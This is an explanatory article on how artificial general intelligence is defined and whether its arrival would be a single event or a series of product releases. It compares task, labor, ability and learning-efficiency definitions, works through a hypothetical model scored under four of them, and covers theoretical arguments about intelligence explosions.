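# Artificial general intelligence and its arrival, as a single event or a series of product releases

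## What AGI means and two pictures of how it arrives

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or surpasses humans across a broad range of tasks. The leading AI companies have made it their goal, but the people who run them disagree about what its arrival will look like. Logan Kilpatrick manages Google AI Studio, which outside developers use to build on Google's models. On December 30, 2024, he wrote that AGI would probably "look a lot like a product release", with many iterations, and with similar products on the market within a short time (Windows Central, *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"*). He was arguing against the view, which he remembered as the consensus four years earlier, that AGI would be an inflection point in history. He thought the less dramatic outcome was probably the best one for humanity.

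In the older picture, AGI arrives at a single moment, sometimes on a specific date. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, goes into operation on January 12, 1992, and Skynet, in the early *Terminator* films, becomes a new order of intelligence on August 29, 1997. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) compares these with a real date, September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released its model Astra and said that AGI might have arrived or be close. The writer Vernor Vinge put forward a more serious version of this picture in 1993 under the name "technological singularity". In it, machines that reach the human level can work on their own design and turn out to be better at it than human engineers. Progress then becomes so fast that nobody living before the change can foresee what follows. On this view, everyone would know whether AGI had arrived.

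But Kilpatrick also wrote that a "straight shot" to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, was looking more probable by the month. This is the plan of Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, whose company Safe Superintelligence intends to build such a system without selling less capable ones first. Kilpatrick had doubted the plan because a company that keeps releasing products builds a commercial lead that is hard for rivals to challenge. He changed his mind after seeing how much models improved when they used more computing power to answer a question. He therefore expected AGI to arrive as a product but thought superintelligence might arrive without any products before it.

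Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2024 that AGI would change the world "much less than we all think", according to Futurism. That November he predicted that within five years people would be remarking that the AGI moment "came and went" with "surprisingly little" change in society, as Windows Central reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. He compared this to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. He said that five years earlier people would have predicted that computers would not pass, but computers then passed and life went on. In a December 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he used the past tense, saying that AGI "kinda went whooshing by".

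Altman predicted a small effect only for the early period, which is a narrower claim than the headlines suggested. In the November interview he also expected an "unbelievably rapid" improvement in technology, and in his essay *Three Observations* he wrote that the long-term changes to society and the economy "will be huge". According to McKay's *OpenAI's Altman*, he told a New York conference in December 2024 that the worst dangers may lie in a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. He also had a commercial reason to play down AGI's arrival, and Kilpatrick releases products for a living. Many analysts suspected Altman of wanting a way out of OpenAI's exclusive technology-sharing deal with Microsoft, according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*. Both men know the industry from the inside, but they were making forecasts. The Turing test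 is only one precedent, and passing it had no economic use of its own.

### Where the term came from

Narrow AI does well at the kind of task it was built for, such as translating, predicting protein structures or playing a game, but cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere. The aim of general AI, according to *Artificial general intelligence*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE, is to carry knowledge from one setting to another and pick up new skills without retraining for each. Generality is separate from skill. A pocket calculator, in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those models. Most people who use the term also expect considerable skill, but rival definitions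 differ over how much skill and at which tasks.

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper presented at a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-copying machines and AI-run factories would set off arms races too fast for diplomacy. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that were at least as complex and fast as the human brain, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and were usable in nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

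Doubt that AGI will arrive at a single moment is as old as the term. Gubrud told his readers about Vinge's singularity, but a few paragraphs earlier he had written that AI would realistically be only roughly humanlike and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". That is hard to reconcile with the singularity. If he was right, there may never be a day when a machine is exactly as capable as a person, because it will be far ahead in some ways while still behind in others.

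Hardly anyone picked the term up from Gubrud. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes the second, independent coinage from which it spread. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was sure to annoy people, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but he thought the existing phrase "strong AI" was worse. It implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed unfair to a chess computer like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The book came out in 2005 by Goertzel's recollection and in 2007 according to IBM. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years after settling on the title.

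Goertzel also had a reservation about the word "general". He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who wants a date for AGI first has to decide how general a system must be to count.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one begins with pre-training, in which a company runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network on thousands of specialized chips and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Post-training then prepares the model for use, for instance by rewarding it for code that works. In *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Kilpatrick said that the improvement in Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash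 came entirely from post-training, yet it coded better than any previous model in the company's more powerful Pro line. He added that outsiders forget about the timing of the big pre-training runs. A company can seem far behind because its next large run has not finished.

After a model is trained, staff and sometimes outsiders score it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, and check it for dangerous abilities. IEEE notes that these assessments now affect whether a company releases a model. A high score may reflect memorization if the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Even without that overlap, a high score does not show how the model solved the problems. Researchers do not agree on any benchmark that would settle whether a system is AGI.

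Release means making the model available to some or all people outside the company. They now get a whole system, which Kilpatrick described as having grown up around the model's weights. It includes web search, the ability to run code, and a "harness", the software that lets a model work through a long task step by step. The product keeps its name as these parts change, so users can find that a model does much more than before even though nobody has trained a new one.

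A company can also release only some of what its model can do. Google built its Omni model to take in any kind of material and produce any other kind, and according to Kilpatrick, all of these combinations worked. Google released only video editing because the quality of the rest was not yet good enough. Readers of the launch announcement would have learned when customers could edit video, but little about when Google's researchers first had a model that could do the rest.

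### Smoothness, speed and notice

When people ask whether AGI will be sudden, they may be asking whether progress comes in even increments or in jumps, how fast it goes, or whether anyone will notice. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though debates often treat them as one.

Suppose AI can do 10 percent of the tasks in an office, and that share rises by five percentage points every month. It reaches 100 percent in a year and a half, so progress is very fast but perfectly smooth. In a second office, the share stays at 10 percent for nine years, jumps to 40 percent in one week when a new model comes out, and stays there for another nine years. Progress there is slow overall but abrupt. If the manager of the first office reviews the software only every two years, she finds 10 percent at one review and 100 percent at the next, and the smooth change will seem sudden to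 her.

Real AI releases partly fit both pictures. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online debate, includes an argument that matches models to levels of schooling: GPT-1, released in June 2018, wrote roughly like an elementary school pupil, GPT-2 like a middle schooler, GPT-3 like a high schooler, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once, and Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, like a graduate student. The whole rise took under six years. The steps were about the same size, but the waits between them ranged from eight months to almost three years. Progress therefore looks smoother as an overall trend than it does launch by launch. The same argument includes the caveat that the comparison is loose, because GPT-4 did very well on the SAT's mathematics section and still made elementary mistakes in arithmetic.

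Progress may also be gradual at first and then speed up. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, expected a "gradual, messy series of innovations" to blur the line between narrow AI and AGI. He also reported that many experts believe machines past that line could start to accelerate their own improvement. Anyone who holds this view agrees with Kilpatrick about the approach to AGI and with Vinge about what follows it. Evidence of a gradual approach is therefore not evidence against a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human-level to far beyond it.

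Gradual change can be consequential and still go unnoticed. Altman said at Stanford in April 2024 that he worried about the subtle dangers of AGI because people are more likely to overlook them than the cataclysmic ones. His example, in Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), was whether society can adapt quickly enough. People can also pay a great deal of attention when little has changed. The essay *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, predicts that some company will declare it has reached AGI, perhaps to raise money, and that people will argue online over whether it counts, even more fiercely if the model is for internal use only, while the world outside looks basically the same as the day before.

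### Three dates of arrival

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, "when did AGI arrive?" would have three reasonable answers: the day a system that meets the definition exists in a laboratory, the day its makers release it, and the time when it has changed work on a large scale. In the *Terminator* films these coincide, because Skynet attacks as soon as it becomes self-aware. Kilpatrick's remark is about the release, and Altman's is mostly about the period after it.

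After developing a model, a company tests it, turns it into a product and sometimes reconsiders before releasing it. In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had slowed Astra, a model it released to the public the following month. Released models have so far taken much longer to change how people work. In the same conversation, which The Next Web covered in *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Altman admitted that he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, but it had not come. He said that people, including himself, keep buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. He still scrolls through his inbox, although he has a tool that could do this for him.

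Altman called this "mostly a product failure". Most of the technology in the iPhone existed before Apple put it together, and he thinks AI still lacks a comparable product. If he is right, a release could be the moment everyone notices, years after the underlying ability existed, so even a series of product releases could include one dramatic day.

The gaps matter to forecasters. If a system met some agreed definition in a laboratory in March 2030, went on sale in February 2031 and had reorganized most office work by 2038, forecasters who had predicted 2030, 2031 and 2038 could all claim to have been right. They could have spent the 2020s believing that they disagreed about the technology when they were predicting different events.

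The dates don't have to come in that order, either. Kilpatrick said in 2026 that AI coding already felt like a narrow superintelligence. He expected the same well before AGI in other fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and finance, and called the result "jagged superintelligence". Systems that don't meet the definition of AGI could then transform the work of programmers and accountants, and the later arrival of one that does might not change much for them.

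## How AGI is defined by tasks, mental abilities, learning and paid work

Most definitions of AGI compare machines with people, but they measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted them by what each counts as achieving AGI: performing tasks, replacing paid labor, reaching a level on a scale of capability, matching a person's mental abilities, or learning new skills efficiently.

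Aguilera Briones then tested against all of these definitions the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only for definitions based on performing tasks. It failed for those based on capability levels, mental abilities and learning. The result for paid work was undecided because the evidence did not show whether AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another judge might have reached somewhat different verdicts. Even the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions, and test results cannot settle those choices.

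### Achieving goals in any environment

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, proposed the most abstract definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula. An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. At each step it takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and keeps the coins after a correct guess. One head is always the best guess if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

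The formula adds up an agent's results across all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward is at most 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The term with K is a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has about one millionth.

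Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The resulting scores match the ordinary idea of generality quite well. Deep Blue gets almost all the possible reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations gets a higher score, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

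Nobody can compute the score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, researchers would have to run every shorter program and check that none gives the same description. Some of these programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so one that is still running might yet produce that description. Researchers can therefore only approximate K, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

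The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. Under that weighting, an agent gets almost no credit for doing brilliantly in a hospital or a law firm, because such environments take a great many bits to describe. The formula ranks agents but doesn't mark any score as the human level, so even someone who could compute it would have to choose a threshold to date the arrival of AGI.

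### Doing most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues saw two advantages in this definition. It doesn't depend on how a system works inside, and economic value offers a possible measure. But they pointed out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price.

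Morris and colleagues also objected that a system creates economic value only after somebody uses it. A laboratory could have a system capable of doing most jobs while laws, ethical concerns or public resistance kept it out of workplaces. They therefore recommend judging a system by what it could do. By that standard, AGI would arrive when a laboratory had a capable enough system, even if it had not yet affected work.

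The word "most" also needs a unit, since it could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, either. Morris and colleagues guessed that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. *AGI*, a brief on definitions and impacts from METR, an organization that tests advanced models, explicitly limits the term to non-physical work. It defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all such work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. This excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing but sets a high standard for non-physical work.

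Which work counts as economically valuable changes as prices change. Once a machine does a job for almost nothing, customers stop paying much for it, and the work that still earns good money is increasingly work that machines can't do. A system could outperform people at most of the work the economy paid for in 2018 and still fall short at most of the work it pays for in 2035. Anyone who uses the charter's definition for a forecast has to specify which year's economy counts.

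Other definitions are based only on money. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to turn the money into $1 million within several months. He called this ability "artificial capable intelligence". Morris and colleagues liked the test's emphasis on long, realistic tasks but thought profit was too narrow a goal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that making a million dollars online seemed to her a misguided definition of human-level intelligence.

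### Scoring breadth and performance separately

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and then proposed their own. They rate performance and breadth on separate scales, so a chess program can rank higher on performance while a chatbot ranks higher on breadth. Performance has five levels above "No AI". An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults.

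Breadth is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was Superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT was general but only Emerging, because it was Competent at short essays and simple code but below that level at most other tasks. To be a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and no public system had done this when the paper came out. Morris and colleagues thought this level best matched what most people had meant by AGI. They put the OpenAI charter's definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso. Two people who predict "AGI by 2030" could therefore mean quite different systems.

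The framework favors a gradual picture of AGI because one of its principles is to focus on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, much as carmakers distinguish levels of driving automation. Its levels describe what a system can do under good conditions, and users may get worse results. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but says it was probably only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts needed for its best work.

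The paper has no list of tasks and no figure for how many a system must pass, and it doesn't settle whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. Its authors expected the required share to be very high but below 100 percent, since people are inconsistent too. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) criticized it for treating breadth as yes-or-no, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and proposed five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Their levels remove the sharp line between narrow and general systems, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

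### Matching ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus. The paper takes its tasks from psychology, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to divide this standard into ten broad abilities. Psychologists derived the theory, a map of human abilities, from a century of test results by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent is AGI.

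| Ability | Example of what the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
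| Working memory | Adding to a list of numbers, then reversing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Naming a person met the day before | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; repeating a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, comparing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
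| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than its predecessor, with gains in seven of the ten abilities. It did not improve at storing memories, retrieving them or working fast. As of August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for these two models, so the much stronger systems released since have no official scores.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, asked what kind of progress each of the missing points would take. Khoja is one of the 33 authors. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8 percent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. The exception was memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough, though only one about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.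 A model's weights are frozen after training, so it starts each session without having learned anything from the last. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and 80 percent by the end of 2030.

Hendrycks and colleagues left money out of their definition of AGI. They noted that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent, and they made the same point against the reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft to define AGI by profit. They also left out physical skills. They admitted that their examples are tied to English and that other weights would be reasonable.

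The sharpest dispute is over whether tools and other workarounds should count. A user can paste a whole codebase or last week's conversation into GPT-5's prompt, and the model can use that text as if it remembered it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as long-term memory, because they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. *a bad definition of agi*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that some AGIs might pass the whole test but that others would rely on workarounds and fail it. Longer trials could show how much this matters in practice. If an AI with a good filing system completes a three-month project as well as an employee does, its score of zero for memory storage is a poor guide to what it can do.

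Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead recommends testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, even though a model then becomes more "intelligent" when someone writes better software around it. It also lists ten faculties, but several differ from those of Hendrycks and colleagues. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) as separate faculties. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the system's percentile in each faculty without combining the results into one score.

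Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. The standard is stricter than that description suggests, because although half of all people beat the median in any one faculty, only about one in a thousand would beat it in all ten if the faculties were independent. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but many ordinary adults would still fail. The framework's only profiles so far are of hypothetical systems. Good tests are missing for attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning, and learning matters most to critics of current models.

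### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it. Suppose one program becomes a good amateur at a new card game after 20 hands and another needs 20 million. They now play equally well and would get the same score on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. His benchmarks therefore use unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent of a private set.

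Legg and Hutter faced the same question when they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid, so the answer depends on whether one looks at learning or at present ability. They chose learning, because solving a hard problem at once may just reflect experience. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects people as a standard, because human cognition is not really general either. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. It also argues that no system with finite resources could perform at human level or better across a truly broad range of tasks. That objection is fair if "broad" means nearly everything, but not if it means what one educated person can do.

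Efficient learning can mean adapting quickly to a new environment or needing little training in total. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the benchmark, measures how well a system copes in a new environment. OpenAI's Astra came close to a perfect score in one test setup, although AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the benchmark's own organizers do not regard this as proof of AGI. Joscha Bach, an early promoter of the idea of AGI, considers all of a system's training. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. By that standard, a model trained on much of the internet is an inefficient learner even if it picks up a new game in minutes.

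An employer may not care about either kind of efficiency. A company that wants its contracts checked pays for correct results, whether the system learned from a thousand contracts or a billion. Learning matters more when the work keeps changing or there are few examples to learn from.

### The case that AGI already exists

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's language models were already AGI. In their view generality is the essential property, and these models could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages, handle more than text and pick up a task from a few examples or none. Agüera y Arcas has since called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities. Musser points out that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, but Agüera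 y Arcas argues that in a language model there is no clean line between language and reasoning. Morris and colleagues replied to the 2023 argument that generality is not enough, because a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong lacks the necessary performance.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a stronger case in *Nature* in February 2026. They required general intelligence to have depth as well as breadth. According to Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the argument, they said it need not be perfect, master every field, resemble a human mind or exceed one. They then considered increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, and GPT-4.5 had passed for human 73 percent of the time in a Turing test, more often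 than the actual humans did. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields. They judged that the leading models had met both. They did not require the highest tier, revolutionary discoveries, because hardly any person reaches it.

In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that behavior can never be enough to show intelligence, because a gigantic table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced the claim that AGI is here to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does. These are serious objections to the claim that the models think. They have less force against definitions like that of Morris and colleagues, which deliberately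 ignore how a system gets its results. They also don't change the effect on employment, since a system can replace workers whether or not it thinks.

Daniel Story's objection is harder to dismiss. Chen and three colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but when critics mention tasks that involve the body, they call the requirement anthropocentric. Story suggested that if people are the standard, one can't drop the human abilities that machines lack. Chen and colleagues could reply that they asked only for "almost all". They also admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, and if so, there is no fact about which month models crossed it.

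The most common reply to such claims is that current models don't keep learning. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, told Scienceline that some people are betting on continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience without forgetting what came before, as the missing piece. Current models do lack this ability, but whether that rules out general intelligence depends on the definition. David Duffy, another participant in the Daily Nous discussion, compared the models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have severe memory problems, and didn't think such deficits made a person any less generally intelligent. But such a patient could hardly do most paid jobs, so a system with the same problem might be AGI for Chen and colleagues but not under OpenAI's charter.

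Chen and colleagues also address efficiency, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. This argument holds if intelligence is present ability, but Chollet would say that it leaves out how efficiently each player learned, which is what he wants to measure. An example from Millière illustrates Chollet's view. An AI model easily drew a pelican riding a bicycle but, when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl drew it correctly right away, although nobody had asked her for such a picture before.

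Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not have done himself, though it worked faster. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalized and verified the proof. That is close to the highest tier of Chen and colleagues, at least in mathematics. But the AGI Society points out that the discovery came from a different, more capable system than the one Goertzel was using, and abilities spread over several systems don't amount to one general system.

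If Agüera y Arcas or the San Diego researchers are right, AGI has already arrived through a series of product releases, and most people did not notice when it did. Their definitions make an unnoticed arrival likely because they do not require any ability that would transform the economy or speed up AI research.

### One invented system under four definitions

The disagreement is easier to see with a single system whose abilities everyone agrees on. Suppose a model called Heron is released in January 2027 and scored on the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues. It scores 100 percent for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; 90 percent for reasoning, working memory and hearing; 80 percent for memory retrieval, vision and speed; and only 10 percent for long-term memory storage.

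Heron also beats the median skilled adult at 92 percent of a large collection of cognitive tasks, most of which take less than a day. It outperforms people at work that accounts for 60 percent of the wages in desk jobs, but only 35 percent of all wages, since it has no body. It needs 200 worked examples to learn a new kind of office task, compared with five for a human trainee.

| Definition | Heron's result | Is Heron AGI? |
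|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Above the median on 92% of tasks | Yes, unless fast learning is compulsory |
| OpenAI charter | 60% of desk wages, 35% of all wages | Yes for desk work, no for all work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 82% of the marks | No |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | 40 times as many examples as a trainee | No |

Heron's makers could truthfully announce that they had built AGI, and a rival could truthfully deny it. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on every number. To apply the charter's definition, they would need to decide which work counts. To choose among the other three definitions, they would need to agree on whether present skill, a complete set of abilities or speed of learning matters most.

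Real systems have uneven profiles like this, which researchers call "jagged", and their performance also varies within each ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a nearly identical one. It cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A user therefore can't judge from a high average whether the next answer is safe to rely on. Respectable scores in each of ten abilities wouldn't settle this either, if the failures are scattered within them.

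### Averages, minimums and the date of arrival

Heron's 82 percent is an average, so its perfect mathematics score partly offsets its poor memory score. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent yet be severely limited by having no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that differ in how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

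$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The scores are s₁ to sₙ, n is the number of abilities, and p controls the trade-off. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores pull the result down more, and as p goes toward minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. For a system that scores 100 in one ability and 25 in another, the result is 62.5 when p is 1, 50 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), 40 when p is −1 (the harmonic mean), and 25 as p goes toward minus infinity.

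Fourati averaged the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score dropped from 58 percent (an earlier version of its total) to 24 percent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7. The exact figures deserve some caution because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 percent depends on the number chosen. Fourati also noted that 24 percent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its best version scored about 18. But percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, and a rough match for one model is weak evidence.

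Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Under this kind of threshold, a system can fail completely at two tasks and still qualify, and it gets no extra credit for doing the other eight exceptionally well.

The choice of rule can move the date of AGI by years. Suppose that each January a successor to Heron gains ten percentage points in every ability that is still below 100. The average rises from 82 in 2027 to 89 in 2028 and 93 in 2029. Memory storage, which started at 10, reaches 90 only in 2035. If AGI means an average of at least 90, it arrives in 2029, with a system that scores 30 percent on memory storage. If it means at least 90 in every ability, it arrives six years later, based on the same test scores.

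The two rules agree only if the bar is 100 percent, because an average can't be perfect unless every score is. Hendrycks and colleagues set it there. Khoja, however, forecasts a total above 95 percent, and a system could come very close to that with half marks for memory and full marks for everything else. His forecast for 2028 might therefore come true with a model that still forgets much of what its users teach it.

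The rule also affects whether AGI seems to arrive suddenly. By 2030 Heron's successor scores 100 percent in nine abilities and 40 percent in memory, an average of 94. If researchers solve the memory problem that year and the next release scores 100 percent in everything, the average rises by six points, less than it did between 2027 and 2028, while the score for the weakest ability rises from 40 to 100 in a single release.

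## Theoretical arguments for sudden and for gradual arrival

Since the 1960s, theorists have argued about whether progress in AI would become sudden once machines can design machines. This is a separate question from how sudden AGI looks under a particular scoring rule. Some claim that the first AGI will appear abruptly, with nothing nearly as good before it. Others claim only that AI will advance rapidly beyond the human level, however it gets there. Most of the famous arguments support the second claim and have little bearing on how the first AGI arrives.

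### Machines that design better machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

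Good's argument shows that an ultraintelligent machine could build one better machine, but an explosion needs a long series of them. Good left that repetition implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and gave no reason to think that the tenth improvement would be as easy as the first. He also started from a machine that already outperforms everyone at every intellectual task, which would now be called superintelligence. His argument therefore applies whether people reach that machine through one breakthrough or through fifty product releases.

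The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the missing question into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

In the formula dI/dt = O/R, dI/dt is the rate at which a system's intelligence rises, O is "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to that effort. Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale and has a recalcitrance of 5. Applying 50 units of effort a year would raise its score by 10 points a year. If the system does the work itself, it might supply 100 units of effort a year once its score reaches 200, and so gain 20 points a year. But if its recalcitrance has also doubled to 10, it would still gain only 10. Whether there is an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how O and R change as the system improves, which the formula doesn't specify.

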